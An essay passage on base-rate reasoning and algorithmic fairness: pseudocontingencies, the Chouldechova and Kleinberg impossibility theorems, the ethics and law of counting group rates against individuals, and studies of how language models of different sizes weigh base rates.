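*Contingency inferences from base rates* (Pivecka, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of twelve patients. Nine get treatment X and three get treatment Y, and nine of the twelve recover.

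| | Recovered | Still ill | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Treatment Y | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Treatment Y did better, but because treatment X and recovery are both common, X can seem to work better. In many experiments, people have made this inference even when the true relationship was the reverse. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies* reports that people rely on the two base rates on average, but that individuals differ considerably in how much they do so.

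Pivecka and colleagues regard the habit as a reasonable shortcut. Remembering how common each thing is takes less effort than remembering how often they occur together, and the base rates limit what the relationship can be. If nine of twelve patients take X and nine of the twelve recover, then between six and nine of the patients on X must have recovered. Treatment X has the higher recovery rate in three of those four possibilities, though they aren't equally likely. In the real data, six of the patients on X recovered, which gives X the lower rate.

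A few-shot prompt could lead a model to make the same error. Suppose the prompt describes nine men, six of whom repaid their loans, and three women, all of whom repaid. A model that tracks each group's rate should rate women as the safer borrowers, but one with the human habit would favour men, because men and repayment are both common in the prompt. None of the experiments above was designed to detect this error, and it isn't clear that anyone has tested language models for it. The loan prompt would be a simple test if researchers also ran it with the sexes swapped, to cancel out any bias the model already has about men and women.

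### Unequal errors from correct probabilities

Groups with different base rates often have different error rates, even when a judge reasons perfectly. The two groups of loan applicants described earlier have default rates of 20% and 40%. In both groups, 60% of defaulters and 15% of repayers have a missed payment, so a missed payment is equally strong evidence of default in both. The lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 60%.

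| | Group with a 20% default rate | Group with a 40% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default with a missed payment | 50% | 73% |
| Chance of default without one | 11% | 24% |
| Applicants refused | 0% | 33% |
| Repayers refused (false positive rate) | 0% | 15% |
| Defaulters refused (true positive rate) | 0% | 60% |

Every probability in the table is correct and the threshold is the same for everyone. Yet applicants who would have repaid have a 15% chance of being refused if they are in the second group and no chance if they are in the first. The missed payment puts applicants in the second group over the threshold because their group has a higher base rate.

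The lender could instead refuse everyone with a missed payment. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 15% and a true positive rate of 60%, which satisfies equalised odds. But half of the people refused in the first group would have defaulted, compared with 73% in the second, so a refusal would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups.

Demographic parity would still fail, because the lender would refuse 24% of the first group and 33% of the second. To refuse 33% of the first group too, it would have to turn away about one in eight of that group's applicants with clean records. Their risk is 11%, yet the lender would be lending to people in the second group whose risk is 24%.

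#### Two impossibility theorems

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on predicting reoffending, that no choice of threshold can avoid this conflict. Her result follows from Bayes' rule. A refusal is itself a piece of evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Among the people refused, therefore,

odds of default = base-rate odds × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

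If both error rates are the same in two groups, the likelihood ratio is also the same, so different base rates give different odds of default among the people refused. In the example, the ratio is 60/15, or 4, and the odds are 1 to 1 in one group and 8 to 3 in the other. A lender that wants those odds to match must let at least one error rate differ between the groups. The only exception is a rule with no false positives, where everyone refused would have defaulted.

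Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

1. The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
2. People without the outcome get the same average probability in both groups.
3. People with the outcome get the same average probability in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average probability for its repayers and y the average for its defaulters. Calibrated probabilities average out to the base rate, so

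p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, so the base rates are equal. Perfect prediction is an exception because x is then 0 and y is 1, which leaves the right-hand side undefined.

The loan probabilities meet the first condition and fail the other two. Repayers get an average probability of 16% in the first group and 31% in the second, while defaulters get 34% in the first and 53% in the second. Better evidence would narrow these differences, but they disappear only when the lender can predict every outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can approximately hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

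Both theorems hold no matter what makes the judgment, so they would apply to a better language model too. Someone still has to decide which condition to give up, and that choice depends partly on whether it is fair to count a group's base rate against one of its members.

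## Whether a group's base rate should count against one person

The argument for using a group's base rate has three premises:

1. The group's recorded base rate is accurate.
2. Adding it to a person's file improves the estimate of what that person will do.
3. A decision about a person should rest on the best available estimate.

If all three hold, a lender should use the group's rate, even though the rate will sometimes count against an applicant who would have repaid. Ignoring the rate can also hurt applicants. In the last section's example, a lender that ignores the groups estimates a 63% risk of default, instead of 50%, for an applicant from the safer group who has missed a payment. If it refuses anyone whose risk is above 60%, it turns her down because of defaults in a group she doesn't belong to.

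According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that fairness requires each group's average risk score to match its base rate, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier.

### Errors and injustice behind a recorded rate

Courts have records of arrests, not of every crime. Suppose 30% of the people released from prison in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 50% of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded rates are then 15% and 24%. A judge who relied on them would put the odds of reoffending 1.8 times as high in the second group, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

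A defender of group rates can reply that this is a reason to correct the rate rather than ignore it. Ignoring the group doesn't remove the error, because the same policing also adds arrests to individual files. A judge who knows that someone comes from a heavily policed group can at least give those arrests less weight. But correcting the rate requires knowing how many crimes go unrecorded, which is hard to find out. The objection is therefore strong for reoffending and weaker for loan defaults, which lenders record fairly reliably.

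An accurate rate can also result from unfair treatment. An abstract from the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) describes the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's objection that people have a right not to have others compound the injustices they have suffered. Suppose women face unjust pressure to take longer parental leave than men, and an employer then prefers male applicants because women take more leave. The employer's statistic is correct, but using it puts women at a further disadvantage.

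But many facts about individuals, such as an applicant's low income, may also be due to discrimination, and a lender that ignored them all would have little left to go on. Hellman's objection is more plausible as a reason to weigh against accuracy than as a ban. It also has more force against group rates than against income, since a low income makes a loan harder to repay, while the group's rate may reflect problems that this applicant doesn't have.

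### When the file already covers the difference

A group's base rate can be accurate and still add nothing once we know the relevant facts about a person. Suppose 10% of loan applicants in one group and 40% in another have missed a payment. In both groups, 50% of those who missed a payment default, and 10% of the rest do. The default rates are then 14% and 26%. But an applicant who missed a payment has a 50% chance of default in either group, because missed payments account for the whole difference between the two rates.

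Someone who adds the group's rate anyway may count the same information twice. If the groups are equally large, a missed payment is four times as common among defaulters as among repayers overall. Multiplying each group's prior odds by 4 gives this applicant a 39% chance of default in the first group and 58% in the second. Bayes' rule gives the same chance in both groups if each group's own likelihood ratio is used, about 6.1 in the first and 2.8 in the second, because the difference between these ratios exactly cancels the difference in base rates.

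The historian John Hope Franklin described a real case of this kind in 2005. The night before he received the highest civilian honour in the United States, he hosted a dinner at a Washington club where most members were white and most attendants were Black. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have told from his clothes that he wasn't one, whatever the staff's racial make-up.

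A loan file is rarely as conclusive as a uniform, so a group's rate often adds information. In the example with default rates of 20% and 40%, the group's rate mattered because a missed payment was equally strong evidence in both groups. A lender can test whether the group adds information by predicting the outcomes of past loans with and without it. The group is likely to add less when the file contains more relevant facts.

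A person's group can still affect a model's judgement when it is withheld, because other facts can reveal it, as they probably did in the census experiment. Withholding the group is known as "fairness through unawareness". Hinsch (2026) criticises this approach, which he considers still dominant, in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*.

### The claim to be judged as an individual

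Some philosophers accept that a group's rate can improve an estimate but deny that a decision should rest on it. Their standard examples are legal cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) discusses a cab that caused an accident on a night when Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town. There is a 60% chance that the cab belonged to Red Cab, yet it seems wrong to hold the company liable for that reason alone.

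In a more extreme case, 95 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and the other five refuse to take part. The security footage is too grainy to identify anyone. Each prisoner is 95% likely to be guilty. Many philosophers think this isn't enough to convict him, although testimony from a witness who is right 85% of the time might be. One explanation is that the witness's report depends on what this prisoner did. If he had refused to take part, the witness would probably not have named him, but the statistic would only have fallen from 95% to 94%.

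By this standard, a group's loan default rate is poor evidence against an applicant, because it would be almost the same whatever she had done. But the standard is hard to apply to predictions. A missed payment is the applicant's own conduct, yet it predicts default only because people who miss payments default more often, which is also a fact about a group.

Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction, as long as people can anticipate which facts will count against them and deliberately avoid them. Applied to loans, this would allow a lender to use missed payments but not sex or race.

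*Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) defends statistical evidence against critics who hold courts to the norms for individual inquirers. Ross points out that courts increasingly face purely statistical evidence because of DNA profiling. Unlike a private person, who can suspend judgment, a court has to reach a verdict. A lender also has to decide, and it can still make mistakes if it refuses to use the group's rate.

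Equality can be a reason to set accurate information aside. Airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are much less likely to carry something forbidden, and many people think this is fairer than singling out the riskier passengers. Group rates also create a particular problem for disadvantaged people, which David Gray Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". A poor person who would repay a loan, for example, may have few ways to show that she differs from others in her neighbourhood.

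#### Moral stakes and belief

Other arguments concern what people may believe about each other. Basu (2019) argues in *Radical moral encroachment* that the evidence needed to justify a belief can depend on the moral stakes, including the risk of wronging someone by believing it. She adds in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong a person, even if nobody acts on it.

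*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that beliefs wrong people. Someone who commits a fallacy has an unjustified belief, but typically owes nobody an apology for it. The paper separates this question from whether moral stakes affect justification. The most plausible version of the view that they do applies to outright beliefs, such as "she will default".

A lender could therefore accept that an applicant's risk is 73% and still require more evidence before treating her as a defaulter. The moral stakes would raise the decision threshold without changing the probability estimate. Robert Long similarly proposes that the threshold should differ between groups if mistakes harm one group more than another. Adjusting the threshold seems a better way to act on moral concerns than distorting the estimate, because anyone can then see how much accuracy the lender is giving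 up, and why.

### What the law forbids

For some decisions, the law has settled whether a group's rate may count. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an employer that made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It interpreted the statute as protecting individuals, so even a true generalization about a group is not a sufficient reason to treat one of its members differently.

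A separate American statute bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so the lender in the example couldn't lawfully refuse applicants because of the default rate for their race or sex. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) note that using group membership to assess guilt in a criminal trial is also illegal, but warn that group base rates may influence judges and jurors anyway.

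### Base-rate intrusion

The same three psychologists had already shown in 2017 how hard it can be to ignore a group's base rate. They designed tasks in which accuracy and fairness required the same answer. In one, a charity chose guests for an event based only on their profession, and doctors were much more likely to be invited than nurses. Most of the doctors were men and most of the nurses were women. Once someone's profession is known, their sex doesn't change their chance of being invited.

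People let the base rate influence them anyway. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.2 and a female doctor's at 4.4. The psychologists called this base-rate intrusion and found it again with race, nationality and age.

People gave male nurses a lower rating (3.7) than female nurses (5.6), even though men in this story were more likely to be doctors, and so more likely to be invited. This suggests that people weren't adding a group's rate to their estimate. They may instead have been rating how typical each person was of the profession, as people do when they judge by representativeness.

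The psychologists nearly eliminated the effect, but only by making three changes together. They removed the statement that the charity would invite more men and the explicit information about which sex tended to be doctors, and they described each person as a particular individual. The ratings were then 5.8 for male doctors and 5.5 for female doctors, and 4.5 for male nurses and 4.6 for female nurses. The effect therefore depends a lot on the wording, though the psychologists argue that the original version was closer to everyday life, where differences between groups are easy to notice.

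### Using a group's rate and condemning it

In the 2018 paper, Cao and colleagues studied cases where the group's rate is relevant. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. If nurses sometimes perform minor surgery and most doctors are men, the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But 93% of people answered that the two were equally likely to be doctors. They also rated "Person X", who had said the man was more likely, an average of 2.3 out of 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

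This disapproval affected how much money people shared with Person X. Out of 30 cents, they gave 4 cents on average if X had favoured the man and 10 cents if X had called the two equally likely. But they were close to neutral when X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers. The base rate can't fully explain this difference, since butchers and doctors have similar sex ratios.

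When asked for probabilities, people used the base rate themselves. In the last experiment, 348 people considered a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. On average, they gave the man a 90% chance of being the pilot if he had talked to air traffic control, and the woman a 68% chance if she had. Their estimates of the base rate and the evidence implied 94% and 63%. The same people then gave Person X's statement about doctors an average rating of 3.3, below the neutral 4. Even those who gave X the lowest possible rating tended to favour the man in their own estimates.

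Cao and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily hypocrisy. People may have thought that someone who makes such a remark is more likely to be sexist than to be a statistician, in which case they were also judging Person X by a base rate.

### The same tests on language models

Vitali and Banaji repeated this work with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models, in five experiments with over 5,000 trials. The last of them used the airline problem followed by the statement about doctors:

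| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the pilot, before any evidence (median) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a man who talked to air traffic control is the pilot (mean) | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that a woman who did so is the pilot (mean) | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Rating of Person X, from 1 to 7 (mean) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The models' higher starting estimates aren't necessarily worse than people's. For example, if 90% of pilots are men and 75% of flight attendants are women, the odds that the man is the pilot are (0.9 × 0.75)/(0.1 × 0.25), or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

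A more serious problem is that the estimates depended on the order of the questions. GPT-4o's median was 95% when the question about how many pilots and flight attendants talk to air traffic control came first, and 80% when it came last. In the hospital version, Claude's median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 71% in one order and 50% in the other. People's medians differed by at most 5 points between orders.

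GPT-4o's answers also resemble base-rate intrusion. In every trial about a woman, it estimated that no flight attendants talk to air traffic control. If that is true, a woman who did so must be the pilot, yet GPT-4o gave her only a 92% chance of being the pilot on average. Asking about the evidence first raised its median answer from 95% to 100% in the airline problem but lowered it from 99% to 95% in the hospital problem, so changing the order isn't a dependable remedy.

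#### Are the models hypocritical?

The models' low ratings of Person X are consistent with their earlier answers that nurses never operate, and both models always rated the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. They were more clearly inconsistent in giving men and women different chances of being the pilot, since by their own figures sex hardly mattered.

An experiment with other professions is better evidence that the models object to such statements even when they are reasonable. Many people who carve up a pig are not butchers, so it is relevant that most butchers are men. People were fairly neutral about Person X, but both models still condemned the statement. However, the models didn't estimate any probabilities in that experiment, so it doesn't show them criticising their own reasoning.

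The condemnation affected only Claude's treatment of Person X. When the models had imaginary money to share, Claude typically gave X nothing if X favoured the man and 15 cents if X called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases.

#### Models that decide and models that review

A company might use one model to assess applicants and another to review the assessments for fairness. If the reviewer behaves like the models in these experiments, it could reject an explanation that mentions a group's base rate but approve a decision that relied on the rate without mentioning it. These experiments did not test this directly, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, using the same model for both jobs would not guarantee that it applied the same rule in each.

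The company should therefore decide for itself, within the law, whether group rates may count, and give both models the same instruction. It can then run each file twice, changing only the applicant's group, and compare the probabilities. A difference would show that the group had affected the assessment, even if the explanation didn't mention it. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because other facts in the file might still reveal the group.

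## Whether larger models handle base rates better

Larger models, usually meaning those with more parameters (weights), seem harder to sway with a lopsided set of examples, though not in every test. They follow Bayes' rule more closely on some tasks and less closely on others, and there is little sign that size alone makes them fairer between groups. An improvement in one of these areas doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others.

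### Resistance to a skewed prompt

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra, a family of open models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, and released instruction-tuned versions. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), majority label bias was weaker in the larger models and in the instruction-tuned ones. Comparing models within one family tests the effect of size better than comparing rival companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

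An earlier comparison of open models, *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues, December 2023), had less consistent results. It used text-classification prompts whose examples leaned towards one label. Some models resisted this skew well and others did not, and the same model could do well on one task and badly on another. Model size and fuller instructions in the prompt both contributed to resistance, and fuller instructions cost much less than a larger model.

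A model's label can stay the same when the examples are skewed, even if the model gives the base rate full weight. Suppose the examples change from an even split to nine repaid loans for every default, and two models both adopt the new rate, as Bayes' rule requires if the examples are a random sample. Both divide the odds of default by nine. The smaller model extracts little evidence from a particular file and assigns it a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of default, so its probability of default falls from 75% to 25% and its label changes to repaid. The larger model extracts more evidence from the same file and assigns it a ratio of 30, so its probability falls only from 97% to 77% and its label is still default.

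A researcher who recorded only the labels would call the larger model robust and the smaller one biased, although both weighted the base rate correctly. Larger models are generally better at reading evidence, which probably explains some of their apparent resistance to skewed base rates. Recording the odds would show how much, because they should change ninefold in both models.

However, some evidence suggests that skewed examples can affect more capable models more. In *DecodingTrust*, the most skewed examples widened GPT-4's equalised odds gap by 22 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 14. A more capable model may be better at picking up patterns in the examples, even misleading ones.

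#### Reversed labels

A 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, is the best-known evidence that size makes models follow their examples more closely. Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labelled negative. Small models mostly kept labelling reviews by their ordinary meaning. The largest models followed the reversed labels, often so consistently that they scored well below chance against the true labels.

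When the labels were reversed, the large models learned a new relationship between text and label from the prompt, even though it contradicted their training. This shows how they use evidence, but it doesn't test how they use base rates, because if half the examples are positive and half are negative, reversing every label doesn't change the split.

If large models replace a base rate they learned in training just as readily, the effect depends on how the author chose the examples. A random sample from the target population would correct an outdated default rate, but an arranged set could replace a roughly correct rate with a wrong one. Varying the mix of outcomes in the examples at each model size would show whether this replacement happens, which tests with reversed labels can't do.

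Instruction tuning had a different effect from size in these experiments. It made models better at learning new relationships from examples, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning even more, so examples that contradicted that meaning were less likely to change their answers.

### Closeness to Bayes' rule

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models saw up to 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each request for a prediction included the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count. The correct probability of heads was (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), as in the loan prompt.

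All the models' answers generally moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, as if they neglected the rate in the flips, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%, as if they gave that rate too much weight.

The overweighting may not be real, however. The models had to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and Samanta and colleagues took the probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. If the coin favours heads, a model that always picks the likelier side could estimate the rate correctly and still give "heads" a probability near 100%. Asking the same models for the percentage of heads they expect would show whether the larger ones misjudge the rate.

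With one flip per message, the smallest Qwen model's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average. A model that answered 50% every time would have been off by only about 18, so excessive caution can't explain the error. The error fell to 15 points with ten flips per message and was 18 with all 100 in one message. How the flips were grouped mattered much less for larger models.

#### Inferring what kind of person someone is

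A second task in the same paper is closer to judging people. The prompt described four types of film viewer and stated that they made up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of users. It also gave each type's average rating for 50 films, with the titles replaced by labels such as "Item 14". The model then received one user's ratings one at a time and had to work out the user's type and predict how the user would rate another film.

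The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian answer. The distance is the percentage of probability that would have to move between options to make the two match, so 0 is a perfect match and 100 is complete disagreement.

| | User's type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
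| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

In both families, the largest model was closest to Bayes' rule on the user's type but furthest from it on the rating. Some distance is unavoidable because the prompt gave only average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings for each type. This limitation was the same for every model, so it doesn't explain why the distance for ratings grew with model size.

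Overconfidence would explain this result. Suppose the correct answer is a 40% chance of four stars, with the other 60% spread over the remaining ratings. A model that puts 100% on four stars has picked the most likely rating, but its distance from the correct probabilities is 60. A smaller model that spreads its probability more evenly would score better without knowing any more about the user. As with the coins, the larger models may have been choosing an answer instead of expressing a probability.

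The shares of the four types never changed, so the experiment can't show how much weight the models gave them. Researchers could find out by swapping the 12% and 42% shares while keeping the user's ratings the same. The odds of the type that went from 12% to 42%, against the type it swapped with, should then be 12.25 times as high as before.

#### Medical urgency

The larger models also favoured the extreme categories when they judged how urgently patients needed care. Samanta and colleagues used 100 cases, split evenly between emergency, urgent, observation and routine. When patients described their symptoms plainly, the largest models recognised nearly every emergency. But the models often misclassified urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates between 54% and 95%. Smaller models tended to rate observation cases as urgent, while larger ones tended to rate them as routine.

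A wrong base rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model that used the base rates of ordinary practice would lean towards routine, which fits the way the larger models moved observation cases down to routine. But it should also label few cases as emergencies, and these models labelled too many. A bias towards not missing emergencies could explain the cases moved up to emergency, but not the ones moved down to routine.

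### Belief errors in commercial models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave commercial models the original engineer problem as part of a set of psychology experiments. They tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large one, a smaller one of about the same age and an older one. The models answered ten questions about beliefs, one of them on base rates, and six about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Each model answered each question 100 times.

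On the belief questions, the large models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older ones and 24 points more often than the smaller ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. (On the preference questions, the larger models were *less* rational and more like people.)

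These averages are a poor guide to how models handle base rates, because they cover errors as different as the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence. On the engineer problem, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers in all 100 attempts. Claude 3 Opus, another large model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the ten questions together but gave no rational answers to this one. A tenth of its answers to the engineer problem resembled people's, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

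The size comparison is also weaker than it looks. Most of the companies haven't published parameter counts, and Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scores slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge. The best pair for comparing sizes is Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, because they have similar designs and training data.

#### A conflict with the professor problem

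The perfect scores are surprising because Li and Rui tested the same four large models on the professor problem, and all four largely neglected the base rate when the description fitted a stereotype.

Several differences between the prompts could explain this. Bini and colleagues used the 1973 description of Jack almost word for word, so the problem and its solution were probably in the models' training data. They also put the versions with 70 and 30 engineers in a single prompt, which draws attention to the one number that changes. And they asked the models to report whether their reasoning was intuitive or based on "analytical thinking and calculations", which may have had the same effect as Li and Rui's change from "indicate" to "compute".

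If it did, the result helps answer whether "compute" works as a signal or by giving the model room to write out the steps, which Li and Rui left open. The models had to give the probability before a brief explanation, so they had no room to write out the steps before answering. This suggests that a signal might be enough. But a model that remembered the solution wouldn't need a signal, so a new description would be a better test.

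A model could also pass the odds-ratio test perfectly by answering 70% and 30%, ignoring everything it had read about Jack. The probabilities themselves would show whether the models combined the description with the base rate or only repeated the base rate.

#### Falling back on the average

Another experiment in the same paper involves an error much like base-rate neglect. The models saw a chart of 40 numbers and forecast the next ones. The numbers tended to return to their long-run average, quickly in some series and slowly in others. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly they return relies too much on the latest number and too little on the average, much as someone who neglects a base rate relies too much on the description.

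The smaller models made this mistake, as people do. The larger models mostly avoided it when forecasting one step ahead, but made it on the harder task of forecasting five steps ahead. The larger models also became more biased when the prompt gave them the formula behind the numbers, although the formula had made no difference to people.

### Size, instruction tuning and reasoning

In many comparisons between small and large models, the models differ in more than size. Li and Rui's strongest models, for example, were larger, newer and better trained than the weakest ones. The Pythia models, none of them instruction-tuned, are a cleaner comparison. Their size made little difference to how well they learned a coin's bias.

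Instruction tuning can produce the pattern in the coin flips without any change in model size. In Cruz and colleagues' census experiment, tuned models gave far more extreme scores than untuned versions of the same models. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and much less so after the later stages of training. All seven models that Samanta and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned. Larger models might respond more strongly to tuning, or they might overshoot even without it. Untuned versions of both model families are public, so repeating the coin flips with them would help settle this.

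In the coin-flip and film-rating tests, the models could not reason before answering because their probabilities were taken from the first letter of the reply, so the results only describe immediate judgments. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, turning on a model's reasoning mode brought its probabilities much closer to Bayes' rule with no change in size. For someone choosing a model to assess loan applicants, letting it reason may matter more than choosing the largest one, at least when the prompt supplies the numbers.

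### Fairness between groups

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) tested how model size affects predictions of reoffending. They used Anthropic's models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They chose the task as an example of a harmful ability that might appear unnoticed as models grow, and they oppose using language models for it.

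Each prompt contained 50 labelled examples, drawn at random from the records, followed by a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. One version also gave the defendant's race. The model predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Larger models were more accurate. The largest was right 63% of the time, whether or not the prompt included race, compared with 66% for the commercial risk score COMPAS.

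The errors became more unequal as well. From about 12 billion parameters upwards, the false positive rate for Black defendants rose relative to the rate for white defendants. In the largest model it was 1.5 times as high without race in the prompt and 2.21 times as high with it:

| | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, white defendants | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
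| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |
| Largest model, race included | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |

(The model's two rates imply a ratio closer to 2.4, so the reported figures don't quite agree.)

The model was less fair than COMPAS when measured by the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates, but slightly fairer when measured by the difference, which was 17 percentage points for the model and 21 for COMPAS. It also wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups. The two measures give different results because the model flagged people less often. A stricter threshold lowers both false positive rates but can raise the ratio between them, so some of the difference from COMPAS may come from the threshold rather than the treatment of race.

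The small models' better ratios are only weak evidence that they judge defendants more fairly. A model that can't predict reoffending at all will have a ratio near 1, and the ratio can rise simply because the model's answers start to depend on the defendants' records. Where recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, as they do in these data, even correct probabilities can produce unequal errors. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size on another measure, the ratio of the model's accuracy for Black and white defendants.

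The comparison between the two prompts is more informative because the model and the defendants are the same. Adding race made the errors more unequal without making the predictions noticeably more accurate. If a defendant's race had given the model useful information about the base rate, accuracy should have improved at least a little. In the earlier experiment from which the prompt's wording was taken, people's accuracy and fairness hardly changed when race was included.

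The experiment can't show that the model overweighted the groups' base rates, because it varied the size of the model and never the base rate. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 50 examples had reoffended, or how many in each group. Chance alone could have made the examples misleading. If half of them were Black defendants and half were white, and both groups had the same reoffending rate of about 45%, the rates in the two sets of 25 would typically differ by about 14 percentage points. The model might have followed such a difference, relied on associations from training, or given prior convictions different weight depending on the defendant's race. Ganguli and colleagues suspect a combination of bias in the examples and bias from training.

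Later evidence also suggests that greater accuracy doesn't bring equal treatment. When predicting census incomes, GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as conventional statistical models but had a much larger gap between men and women.

A better experiment would vary model size and base rate together. Researchers could give models of several sizes the same defendants, with 10, 25 or 40 reoffenders among the 50 examples, and state whether the examples were chosen at random or by hand. They could then change the rate for one group while holding the other's fixed. Comparing the odds the models give would show whether larger models respond more to a base rate, and comparing random with hand-picked examples would show whether they are better at ignoring it when they should.
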